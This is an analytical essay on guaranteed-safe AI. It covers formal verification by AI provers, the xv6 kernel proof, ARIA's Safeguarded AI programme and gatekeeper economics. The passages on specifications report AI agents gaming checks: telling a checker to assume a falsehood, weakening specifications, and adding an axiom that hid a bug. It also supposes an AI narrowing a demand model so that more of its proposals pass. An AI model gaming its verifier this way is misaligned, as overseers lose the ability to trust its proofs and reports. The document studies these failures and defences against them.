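Waymo's data measure the learned driver, the check, the sensors and the maps together, so they can't show how many crashes the check prevented. Comparing companies doesn't isolate the check either, because their sensors also differ. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, by Mobileye's two leaders, classifies Waymo as a compound system centred on lidar, Tesla as an end-to-end system with only cameras, and Mobileye as a compound system centred on cameras. If Waymo has fewer crashes than Tesla, the lidar could be the reason. Waymo credits its combination of sensors and says its detailed maps are very helpful in poor visibility.

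The operating area matters too, since a company that chooses its cities and maps them first avoids many surprises. Human supervision also matters, because a person who can take over is partly responsible for a low crash rate, and even a driverless car can get help from people elsewhere. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, who also worked on the analysis of RSS, calls remote assistance "the unlikely hero" of rare situations and wants companies to take its effectiveness more seriously.

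Whatever its crash rate, a car with a separate check can record which rule a rejected plan broke, and its maker can retrain the driving model without changing the rule. To find out how much safer the check makes the car, a company would have to publish how often the check intervened. It would also have to use simulation to estimate how many of those interventions prevented a collision and how many only delayed the passengers, which would be the safety tax.

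### Evidence in place of proof

So far, combined designs have done well in the market. Waymo has built a large driverless service with a mostly learned driver and a separate check, and Mobileye and General Motors also favour combined designs. This is modest support for the narrow claim, because checking every plan hasn't stopped Waymo from competing. But Waymo has also worked on this for more than 15 years, and driving many miles doesn't show that the service makes money. A cheaper system that used only cameras and one network could still win if it became safe enough.

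None of these companies has proved that its cars are safe. The RSS proof is a real mathematical proof, but it is about idealised cars whose positions are known. Waymo relies on a safety case, which Waymo (2023) describes as an explanation of how a company decides its system is safe enough, with evidence for that decision. TÜV SÜD, a German certification body, recommended Mobileye's safety management system in March 2026 after a year-long review, but according to Mobileye (2026), the review covered processes, policies and responsibilities.

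Testing runs into the same difficulty with cars as with airliners, and in 2017 the inventors of RSS called it naive to rely on miles driven. Their target was a thousandth of the fatality rate they used for human drivers. A company would need to drive about 30 billion miles to demonstrate that, and start again after every change to the planning software. Waymo has driven less than 1% of that distance. At its spring 2026 pace of about 4 million miles a week, the full distance would take more than 140 years. The inventors also objected to replacing the missing miles with simulation, because a simulator that correctly predicts the accidents of one version of the software may leave out an odd manoeuvre that only the next version makes.

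Their argument is still correct for the target they chose, but Waymo expanded by meeting a much lower one. Showing that a car causes fewer serious injuries than the average human driver takes far fewer miles, and riders and regulators have accepted such evidence. Mobileye's first taxis won't quickly show whether RSS does better. If 100 of them each drove 50,000 miles in a year, they would cover 5 million miles, in which human drivers would have, on average, about one serious-injury crash.

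## Does AI that writes proofs remove the cost?

Ammann is counting on AI to supply the expert labour that proof requires, and for software it has started to.

### A checker that trains the prover

A language model receives a formal specification and writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A checker such as Lean either accepts the proof or returns an error message, in which case the model tries again. Developers can also train the model by rewarding it for proofs that the checker accepts. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) applies this kind of training to verified code.

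Training AI to write proofs applies learning and search, the methods Sutton favors, to verification. A model trained on human ratings may learn to flatter its raters, but a correct checker rejects every invalid proof. The checker also takes very little compute to run, so how much the model can practice depends on the available compute rather than the supply of experts.

The method worked first in mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which the company described in *Nature* in November 2025, learned by trying to prove millions of statements that another model had translated into Lean. For the hardest problems, it also generated variants and practised on those. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest. Its combined score with a separate geometry program matched that of a silver medallist, though the computation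 took days.

In April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The system uses a general model to sketch a proof and split it into smaller claims, and a prover to fill in each one in Lean. It proved 49 of the 658 university competition problems in PutnamBench, or about 7%. By August, ByteDance's Seed-Prover had proved more than 50% of them.

### Proofs about programs

Provers for mathematics could be trained on more than 100,000 formal theorems, while the largest test sets for verified software had fewer than 1,000 examples. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, set out to close that gap in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). They use "vericoding" to mean having AI write verified code from a formal specification.

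They collected 12,504 specifications, of which 7,141 are in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. One task is to write a function that adds two binary numbers, each written as a list of 0s and 1s. The specification requires the result to contain only 0s and 1s and to equal the sum of the two numbers. Nine off-the-shelf models each had five attempts on most of the tasks and saw the checker's error messages between attempts.

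| Language | Tasks in the comparison | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

People usually quote the figures in the last column, but a customer who buys one model gets the performance shown in the column before it. Dafny probably scores highest because an automatic solver does much of the proving. Bursuc and colleagues suspect the models did badly in Lean because most of the Lean code they were trained on was mathematics. The models failed more often on longer programs, and most tasks need fewer than 100 lines.

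Scores were already rising quickly. On an older test, in which models complete the proofs of 782 Dafny programs, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in the 2025 experiments. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 claim by the company Harmonic that it scored 96.8% on Verina, a set of 189 Lean tasks where the best of the nine models had scored 15.3%. Harmonic reported its own result, and its system may have had far more than five attempts.

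The 2026 tests moved from single functions to proofs inside whole software projects. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports on 100 tasks from one of these tests, VeriSoftBench. Agents without special tools solved between 93 and 100 of them. The program running the model made a large difference, with GPT-5.6 Sol on a low-effort setting solving all 100 tasks in one program and 67 in another. Adding Lean tools to the second program raised the score to 70 and cut the cost of the run from $44.84 to $33.17, or about 47 cents per solved task. *Vero* (2026) has since introduced a harder test of whether agents can build entire verified projects.

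### Did formal language help?

In mathematics contests, provers that work in Lean have not pulled ahead of general models that reason in ordinary language. The contests are a rough test, but this result suggests that formal structure does not make AI better at reasoning.

For the 2025 olympiad, Google DeepMind used a general Gemini model that worked in English. It and an OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits, which is gold-medal standard. Seed-Prover and a companion geometry program also solved five, in formal language. OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem, which two members of its team described to Scientific American as progress against hallucination. A Lean prover doesn't need to hold back unfinished proofs, because they fail the check.

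The companies used different models and different amounts of computation, so the tie is weak evidence by itself. DeepSeek's comparison of its own models also showed no advantage for the prover. On 15 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying round for the US olympiad, its prover proved 6, while its general model found the right answer to 8. The general model had an easier task because it only had to produce a number.

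By 2026 the AIME could no longer distinguish between good systems. *Magenta* (2026) pairs a model that reasons in ordinary language with a Lean prover and returns the prover's failures to the model. It tested two provers, the specialised Leanstral and the general coding agent Codex, and both produced verified solutions to every problem in that year's exam. The system needed less reasoning with Leanstral. 42% of problems required no second round from the reasoning model, compared with 17% for Codex, and the system reached full marks after about 60,000 reasoning tokens instead of 900,000. However, this token count excludes the checks within each call to Leanstral, which can number in the hundreds.

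So Sutton seems to be right about finding proofs, because general models reached the same level without reasoning in a hand-built formal language. The language still makes it possible to check a proof without an expert, and guaranteed-safe AI relies on that check. Developers can now combine general reasoning with formal checking by letting a model reason as it likes and translate the result afterwards. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said the solution took about 88 hours to develop and another 17 to formalise and verify. On those figures, formalising and verifying the solution added about a fifth to the time.

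### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation on average.

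Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI-written papers have a formal version checked in Lean. If each of the 372 problem families has one main result, about 215 of those results have no formal version. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* quotes a company representative as saying that OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification.

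Errors appeared within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* describes a sign error that invalidated one manuscript's argument and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. The three withdrawals are only 0.4% of the release, but that rate covers just the first day, so it is a poor guide to how many errors remain. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the same group had urged companies to disclose their prompts, which OpenAI did not do here.

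If a proof has a formal version, a reviewer needs to read only the statement and its definitions to know whether the theorem is true. Otherwise, somebody has to follow the whole argument. OpenAI had run into this difficulty in February when it attempted ten research problems, and it noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

A Lean proof doesn't show that the written argument it was translated from is right, though. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a bad proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 it gives −1 and the original gives 1. Asked to put this argument into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid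 proof of the theorem.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in OpenAI's paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper's intermediate steps, not that the paper is wrong. They also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a problem no program can solve in every case. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out translating a particular text well.

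A gatekeeper needs a valid formal proof of the right statement and doesn't use the written argument, so it helps if the AI repairs a bad argument, even without reporting the change. Mistranslating the statement would be far more serious than changing the argument.

### An operating system in 102 days

One test of AI-written proof on real software used xv6, a small operating system that MIT built for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude agents to verify its 6,657-line kernel. The work took 102 days, including the time to build a new framework for reasoning about the hardware. They paid less than $3,000 for AI subscriptions, plus the cost of cloud machines.

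Their main theorem specifies what may appear on the screen. If the user types a command to print "hello world", the system may print only those words or one of a few listed error messages. This must hold even when eight processor cores are running at once and the power can fail at any moment, so almost any serious bug in the kernel would break the proof. The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of proof, or 190 for each line of the kernel. The researchers didn't have to read the proof, because a program called Rocq checked it.

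The proof of the seL4 kernel, which is 1.5 times as long as xv6, took 20.5 person-years. Two researchers worked on xv6 for 102 days, which is at most about one person-year, so the labour per line fell by a factor of at least ten. The proofs aren't equivalent, though. The xv6 proof extends to the machine code, but it doesn't show that the system ever produces any output, or that one program can't spy on another.

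The agents found 11 bugs in xv6. The developers had missed one because they had tested the system only on an emulator, whose startup setting differs from the one the hardware specification requires. On a processor that followed the specification, the kernel would have failed to handle some memory accesses.

Making proofs easier to repair may matter more than making them easier to write. Whenever Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed the xv6 code, an agent fixed all the affected proofs within several hours, whereas even a simple new system call in seL4 had taken about a week of proof work. An agent later moved the whole development from Rocq to Lean with little supervision, and the new version was half as long.

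People still did much of the thinking. The prompts were three times as long as the paper. When the researchers had not fully understood a problem, the agents spent days adding lemmas without making progress, until the researchers discarded the work and stated the goal more precisely. Three parts of the system needed three attempts.

Cryptography is another promising field, since its code is short and its specifications already exist as published standards. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that agents used 125,000 lines to prove roughly 5,100 theorems about cryptographic code in Rust. Most of these proofs were routine, and only 14 were longer than 500 lines.

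### When all code gets cheaper

These savings are large, but AI also makes unverified code cheaper, so a rival who skips the proof saves money too. Suppose a piece of software costs £10 without verification and £100 with it. If AI makes both versions ten times cheaper, they cost £1 and £10, and the verified one is still ten times as expensive.

The ratio could get worse. Suppose £20 of the £100 pays for people to decide what the software should do and to check that the specification says so. If AI doesn't reduce that part, the verified version costs £28, 28 times as much as the ordinary one. But proof has more room to get cheaper than ordinary programming, because much of its cost was labour whose results a proof checker can check.

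| Case | Ordinary | Verified | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | £10 | £100 | 10 | £90 |
| Both fall tenfold | £1 | £10 | 10 | £9 |
| Both fall tenfold, except £20 of human work | £1 | £28 | 28 | £27 |
| Ordinary falls tenfold, verified fiftyfold | £1 | £2 | 2 | £1 |

Whether the ratio matters depends on the buyer. A metro operator needs only one controller, so it cares about the difference in cost rather than the ratio. If bugs in an unverified controller would cost it £50 on average, it will buy a verified one that costs £9 or £27 more, but not one that costs £90 more. Cheaper proofs therefore strengthen the narrow claim in every row of the table, unless AI also improves ordinary testing enough to reduce the expected cost of bugs.

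A company in a race spends its whole budget. If £1,000 buys 100 ordinary features or 10 verified ones, then after both costs fall tenfold it buys 1,000 or 100. Choosing verification means giving up nine-tenths of the output in either case. For such a company, the safety tax falls only if the cost of proof falls faster than the cost of programming.

Nobody seems to have measured the cost of writing software and the cost of proving it correct on the same project over time. The xv6 result suggests that proof now takes at most a tenth of the labour it once did, but the kernel already existed, so we can't compare that with the cost of writing it. *EconCSLib* (2026) shows that the cost of checking formal statements is likely to fall more slowly than the cost of producing proofs. It contains 986,391 lines of Lean written by AI, covering 24 economics papers. The tokens would cost about $16,400 at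 list prices, or under $700 a paper, though frequent use of a faster mode may have pushed the bill towards double that. A person who can read Lean still has to check that the formal statements match the papers, which the developers call the expensive part.

### Who checks the specification?

Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that getting the specification right is now the central bottleneck. A program can be checked against its specification, but only the user knows whether the specification is right. For example, a user who asks to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 might want 1, 2, 3, 4, or might want every repeated number gone, which leaves 1, 3, 4. AI can prove a program correct for either reading, so the proof doesn't show which one the user meant.

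Experts miss such errors too. One specification for a function that finds the common elements of two lists required everything in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it and be provably correct. The specification should also have required every common element to appear in the result.

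Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original task. The models had also tried to pass by telling the checker to assume a falsehood or by replacing the goal with one that is always true, but the researchers could block those tricks automatically. A weak specification is harder to deal with, because the model has satisfied the specification it was given.

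AI can help here as well. Lahiri describes a test that alters correct outputs and counts how many altered outputs the specification still accepts. The test exposed the flaw that reviewers had missed in the common-elements specification. TiCoder looks for inputs on which candidate programs give different outputs, and the user says which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. But these were small, self-contained functions, and it is much easier to say what should happen to a list of five numbers than what an AI that runs a hospital's pharmacy must never do.

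The xv6 project came close to publishing an empty guarantee of this kind. Near the end, the researchers asked an agent whether all the parts were complete and learned that one wasn't. The theorem about surviving a crash assumed that the machine restarted each time with a brand-new disk, so it didn't establish whether files would survive. Rocq had correctly accepted the proof. An agent had recorded the problem in a design document, but in a long list of details that nobody had read to the end. On other occasions, agents changed a specification to make its proof easier, and one added an axiom that hid a bug.

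To trust the final theorem, a reader must accept about 4,600 lines of definitions and a 21,000-line model of the processor. Together they are a fiftieth as long as the proof but nearly four times as long as the kernel. Anyone verifying software for the same processor can reuse the model, which is most of this material. Only about 1,600 lines specify what this system should do.

Certificates for the actions of AI agents have the same limit. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, turns a policy into an arithmetical expression that equals zero exactly when an action complies. Suppose an agent may pay only the amount on an invoice, and only to supplier 3 or supplier 8. The expression is then

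(paid − invoiced)² + (payee − 3)² × (payee − 8)²

Squares are never negative, so the sum is zero only if both parts are zero. The agent can then use cryptography to prove that the sum is zero without revealing the details of the payment. But as Gabbay notes, the certificate doesn't show that the policy is the right one. If supplier 3 sends an invoice for goods it never delivered, the money is lost even though the payment is fully certified.

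### The world model has no such checker

A processor is about the easiest physical object to model, since people design it to follow a written specification. Yet the xv6 proof used the official model of its processor family, which wrongly allowed one core to restore a memory-table entry that another core had just deleted. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the error because they couldn't complete a proof they needed, and the model's developers agreed that it was real. An error that made the proofs easier wouldn't have alerted them in this way, and Rocq would have accepted a valid theorem about a processor that differs from the real one.

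For this reason the project also compares its model with recorded results from an emulator and two processor designs. This works well for a processor because an engineer can run any instruction at any time and see what happens. A water company can't recreate last winter's conditions or cause a drought to see how people respond.

The feedback loop that made proofs easy to produce doesn't work for assumptions about demand. Lean can detect an error in a model's proof within seconds, but no tool can confirm as quickly that demand will always stay between 2 and 5 units a minute. A developer can score a proposed range against past meter readings, but a range that covers all of them gets a perfect score and may still fail on the day a main closes.

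Training would make this worse if the AI could also adjust the demand model. An AI rewarded for approved proposals would gain by narrowing the model's range of demand until more proposals passed, much as the xv6 agents altered specifications that stood in their way. The researchers kept specifications and proofs in separate files so the agents knew which to leave alone. A water company would similarly have to keep the AI from changing the demand model, and someone other than the AI would have to justify it.

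AI can help that person by searching old records for exceptions or suggesting which meters to install. This could shorten years of work to months, but some evidence can't be collected until the events happen.

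## What happened to the British programme that made the bet?

David Dalrymple, lead author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA. He wanted AI to help with both proofs and world models. The programme began in 2024 with the broad claim as its ultimate aim. In late 2025 Dalrymple cancelled its machine-learning part because general AI was improving faster than he had expected. Under his successor, Nora Ammann, the programme turned to proving software secure.

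### The first thesis

In ARIA's first thesis, from early 2024, Dalrymple proposed three uses for AI. Some models would help experts write world models and safety specifications, and people would audit every change. Others would search for proofs. A training process would then turn a powerful general model into a controller that those proofs could show to be safe. The AI that helped with the modelling would stay at roughly human level, but the controller could be far more capable. ARIA told the public to expect guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

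Dalrymple quoted *The Bitter Lesson* in support of his plan. He agreed with Sutton that people can't hard-code a description of the world, so he wanted to build a general language for writing models instead of a fixed list of what they may contain. Differential equations are one such language, since engineers can use them to describe a water tank, a power grid or an epidemic.

He divided the programme into three areas and gave each an objection to refute.

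| Area | Objection | Planned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Nobody can formally specify what makes a system safe in the real world | Software that lets experts who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications |
| Machine learning | AI that provably meets a specification can't compete | A learned controller, tested in simulation, that has proven limits on risk and still outperforms controllers without them |
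| Applications | Customers will buy mainstream AI anyway | An organisation that uses a gated system in its daily work |

The machine-learning area was the programme's most direct test of the safety tax. Dalrymple wanted a guaranteed controller that performed better, both in normal use and when something went wrong, so that he wouldn't have to ask customers to accept worse performance.

### Why rivals might accept gatekeepers

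Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would create a scientific consensus, and that the leading players would then agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. The agreement would last until such systems could defend humanity against rogue AI. He thought it was plausible if that took less than 15 years and the guaranteed systems meanwhile earned more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could earn.

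Dalrymple supported this with a simple game in which two players each choose a safe or a mainstream design. A player who wins the race using mainstream AI and avoids disaster scores 1, the loser scores 0.1, and everyone scores 0 in a disaster. He set the chance of disaster at 50% for a mainstream design and 0.6% for a safe one. A player with a safe design beats a mainstream rival only 5% of the time.

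Safe designs also earn less at first. If they earn a fraction α₀ of mainstream profits for *T* years and the full amount afterwards, the fraction they earn overall is

α = α₀(1 − γ*ᵀ*) + γ*ᵀ*

γ is what £1 in a year's time is worth today, about 95p at the interest rate he used. With α₀ at 16.9% and *T* at ten years, α is about 66%. A safety tax of 83% for a decade therefore removes only about a third of the total value, because most of that value comes after the decade.

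These assumptions give a player the following expected scores:

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by copying the other. An agreement would hold once both players trusted it, but neither would want to go first. With these scores, a player should choose the safe design only if it thinks its rival is at least 57% likely to do the same.

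The result depends heavily on the 50% chance of disaster, which Dalrymple chose to represent ignorance and didn't estimate from evidence. If the chance were below about 34%, a player would gain by choosing the mainstream design even if its rival chose the safe one, and the agreement would collapse. The broad claim therefore depended on rivals believing that the danger was very large and that gatekeepers would work. A successful trial on a power grid could persuade them only about the gatekeepers.

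### The planned trials

ARIA's first call offered £3.5 million for the tooling area. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, which are meant to jointly produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, specifications and proofs. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, at least seven had closed by September 2026 and at least 11 were still running. In early 2025 ARIA offered another £14.2 million for the software itself, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

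For the applications area, Dalrymple looked for fields with well-understood science and controllers already in use, so researchers could compare a gated system with current practice. The fields he considered included grid balancing, clinical trials and mobile-phone networks. He wanted the programme to produce at least one demonstration that beat existing operations on both performance and robustness, in a field where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

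ARIA set aside £5.4 million for a first phase, in which teams would collect requirements and data and set up benchmarks. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams took part, two of them led from Oxford.

One of the application teams, from the start-up HASH, studied how AI could make drug supply chains more reliable. ARIA says the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified the most promising uses. The team is now working with industrial partners. This is useful preparation, because the models need to include what delays the drugs. But ARIA's account doesn't mention any test of a guaranteed system against the planners and software that companies use today, which was the purpose of the second phase.

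### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work

The machine-learning area was due to receive £18 million, nearly a third of the budget. ARIA planned to give all of it to one organisation, which would run the whole research agenda. Applications closed on 1 October 2025. ARIA had already funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals.

Dalrymple explained the cancellation in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November. Every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, as had the results from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. He now expected general models to acquire many of the abilities he needed "soon by default", so a dedicated team would add much less. He told colleagues that ARIA would probably not choose any of the applicants. The agency's technology chief suggested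 stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed.

The decision made sense if Dalrymple's forecast was right, because there is little point in spending £18 million on abilities that other companies are about to supply. But he also gave up some control, since the companies now developing these abilities can decide for themselves what is safe to release. In 2024 he had wanted the work done under strict security, with a board making that decision, because a method of making AI obey any specification would also serve people with harmful specifications.

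The £18 million went to tooling instead. Dalrymple widened the toolkit's purpose from controllers for physical systems to software, hardware and groups of AI agents. He favoured a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration, to protect infrastructure like power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once used dedicated wires now run over the internet. He thought work on information technology would have an effect sooner, because its developers quickly find out whether something works.

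He also expected AI companies to use the free toolkit to train their next models, because a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. ARIA would supply the checker and rely on general AI for the skill, so the improved models would make the toolkit more useful.

### Why the field trials stopped too

Early in 2026 ARIA dropped the second phase of the applications area. Its trials were supposed to show developers a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, since a gatekeeper can't keep a dangerous ability from people who can already get it elsewhere. ARIA concluded that rapid progress had proved this assumption false.

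This is a good reason to doubt the broad claim, but little reason to doubt the narrow one. A grid operator might still want a controller with a guarantee, even if chatbots are widely available. So ARIA ended its main test of demand in safety-critical industries largely because it no longer served a larger strategy. ARIA also had a more urgent use for the money, since AI was making cyberattacks easier. The first-phase projects could run to their scheduled end, and ARIA considered extending a few of them.

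### The second thesis

Ammann published a new thesis in May 2026, after Dalrymple had become technical adviser. She wrote that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. The central problem it now addressed was that AI agents write software much faster than people can check it.

Ammann kept the plan for a general modelling language and added tools for large numbers of AI agents that write proofs in parallel. Existing proof software stores text files for people to read. She wants a database that records the meaning of what it stores and accepts a theorem only with a valid proof. Suppose one agent raises the water tank's inflow from 4 to 7 while another lowers the tank's permitted level from 100 to 95. Each change is safe alone, because the water would reach at most 100 with the higher inflow and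 94 with the original one. Together they are unsafe, because the water could reach 100 when the limit is 95. Ordinary version control would merge the two edits if they were on different lines, but Ammann's database would report which rule the combination broke.

People would still have to audit the specifications and assumptions, so part of the work is finding ways for a small team to supervise many agents. A proof checker can't make a hostile agent do useful work or suggest honest assumptions. Ammann admits that the benefit depends on how reliable and well-aligned the agents are, and lists as an open question whether leading models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030".

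### Cybersecurity first

The new thesis still mentions power grids and medical devices, but the applications area begins with cybersecurity. In its call of 20 May, ARIA argued that software security can favour the defender. If an attacker can only send data to a program, and engineers have proved that no data can make the program violate its specification, there is no such input for the attacker to find. The HACMS helicopter had shown that this could work, and Kathleen Fisher, who led the HACMS programme, has since become ARIA's chief executive.

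ARIA estimated that a robust solution would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide. It started from the total cost of cyberattacks, several trillion pounds, and counted only the 30 to 40% that don't rely on methods such as phishing or tampering with suppliers. ARIA accepts that the excluded attacks are serious and need other defences. The estimate is for protecting practically all the world's software, so it is a poor guide to what a few verified components would be worth.

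The call offered £20 million for three to six "blue teams", who would build and verify software, and one independent "red team", who would attack it. The work runs in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building and proving a component, the red team spends a week trying to break it, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the result and choosing a new target. The red team can watch the development throughout. ARIA expected each blue team to have only two to four people but to spend up to £200,000 on computing in each cycle, a budget that makes sense only if AI does most of the proving.

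By early autumn ARIA had awarded £22 million to eight projects, whose targets include code on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. Its call for blue teams is still open, and Innovate UK Business Connect gives 31 October 2026 as the next cut-off. If the first projects started on 1 September as planned, the red team's first attacks are due in mid-October. There can't yet be results from a full cycle, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

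### Did the bitter lesson defeat the programme?

On one reading, Sutton's forecast came true inside the programme. He had warned against planning projects as though computing power were fixed. Dalrymple planned to use specialised AI for work that would last until 2027, but about a year and a half after the start, general models had made the specialised AI look unnecessary. The programme then dropped its effort to build agreement around gatekeepers.

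There is a lot of truth in this, but Dalrymple only forecast that general AI would beat the specialised models. No team had received the main grant, so nobody could compare the two. The cancelled models were also a poor example of what Sutton opposed, since the researchers would have built them by further training general models. The hand-designed parts, such as the modelling language and the proof checker, survived and received more money.

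The behaviour of companies and governments hurt the broad claim more than any technical defeat did. In Dalrymple's game, even a safe design that works perfectly loses if the players don't expect each other to choose it. Rapid progress probably made this worse by leaving less time to build trust in something nobody had yet demonstrated.

On the other reading, progress that ARIA didn't pay for made verification easier and more valuable. Ammann argues this in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. Her best example is zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer. Developers of the proof language Lean used general AI with no special training in proof to rewrite zlib in Lean. They also proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. Dalrymple had expected this kind of ability to arrive by default.

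AI also creates the demand for proofs. It recently found a flaw in OpenBSD, an unusually secure operating system, that had survived 27 years of expert inspection. Ammann argues that such tools help attackers and defenders about equally, but that defenders then need time to install each repair. A proof can remove a whole class of flaws before anyone looks for them. If AI lets many more people mount skilled attacks, proofs that once cost too much may become worth paying for.

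The second reading is more convincing for software, though Ammann concedes that formal methods are still a specialist's tool and that correct specifications for real systems are hard to write. The zlib theorem fits in one sentence, but a firewall needs a long list of rules about who may send what to whom. The blue teams will find out how far AI can help write such specifications. Their work is closest to the middle claim, particularly where they build barriers to contain AI agents.

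Guarantees about the physical world also need a world model. ARIA planned to measure how well a guaranteed controller performs, first in simulation and then in real use, but it cancelled both tests. The programme therefore still has no figure for how much performance a grid operator would lose by using a gatekeeper.

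## Could law or an agreed slowdown make the bet pay?

In May 2026, Ammann thought a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. By the end of November, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both asking for common safety rules, partly because a careful company can fall behind its rivals. Such rules could make a design viable even if it would lose in competition without them, because customers couldn't switch to an unrestricted product if no company were allowed to sell one.

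### How a common rule changes the race

Suppose two companies equally split a £100 billion-a-year market for AI assistants. If only one puts its assistant behind a gatekeeper, most customers choose the more capable product, and the careful company keeps £10 billion of sales. If both have to use gatekeepers, they equally split a smaller market of £85 billion. Caution costs a company £40 billion a year in sales when it acts alone and £7.5 billion when the rule covers both. Customers still get a less capable assistant, so the safety tax remains, but it no longer falls mainly on whichever company is more careful.

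The rule also gives each company a reason to cheat. A company that secretly removed its gatekeeper would raise its sales from £42.5 billion to £90 billion. To deter this, the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught has to exceed the £47.5 billion gain.

| Chance of catching the cheat | Fine needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 10% | £475 billion |
| 50% | £95 billion |
| 95% | £50 billion |

Few companies could pay the first of these fines, so the rule depends on a high chance of detection. Proof certificates can make detection likely in some places. For example, a power station could use a checker that rejects every command without a valid proof.

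Liability can change which system people choose without any rule about design. In the earlier example of the £20 million accident, a court that made the buyer pay for the damage would reverse his preference for the unrestricted system. But a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose an AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a £1 trillion disaster, and its developer is worth £10 billion. The expected damage is £1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only £10 million, so it has no financial reason to spend £50 million on a proof that would prevent the disaster. Liability therefore works much better for car crashes and faulty insulin pumps than for the disasters behind the broad claim.

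Under the outline for legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November, a company that obeys the safety rules could still be sued, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). That would leave developers with a reason to do more than the legal minimum.

### Proof as a legal standard

Dalrymple and his co-authors want to place the burden of proof on developers. This matters most when nobody knows whether a system is safe, because the developer would have to delay the release until it could show that the system is safe, rather than release it while the government tries to show that it is dangerous.

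Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could set the required level of safety with a societal risk curve, which limits how often harm of each size may occur. For instance, a government might tolerate an accident that kills ten people once a century, and one that kills a thousand once every 100,000 years. The developer would have to list the assumptions behind its estimate, and regulators or members of the public could challenge them. In the water tank example, a resident could have asked why the engineers ruled out a demand of 1.

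They also expect certificates to help parties who distrust each other. They point out that several nuclear treaties were possible largely because each side could verify that the other wasn't using its nuclear activities for military purposes. Ammann gives the example of a computing cluster whose owner could use cryptography to prove that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the run. If the parties had instead agreed on a limit that only tests and red-teaming could check, the owner would probably have to show its rivals commercially sensitive data.

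This is a good argument for properties that a machine can count. But a model trained with a permitted amount of computation may still be dangerous, so such a certificate helps enforce a slowdown without guaranteeing anything about the model.

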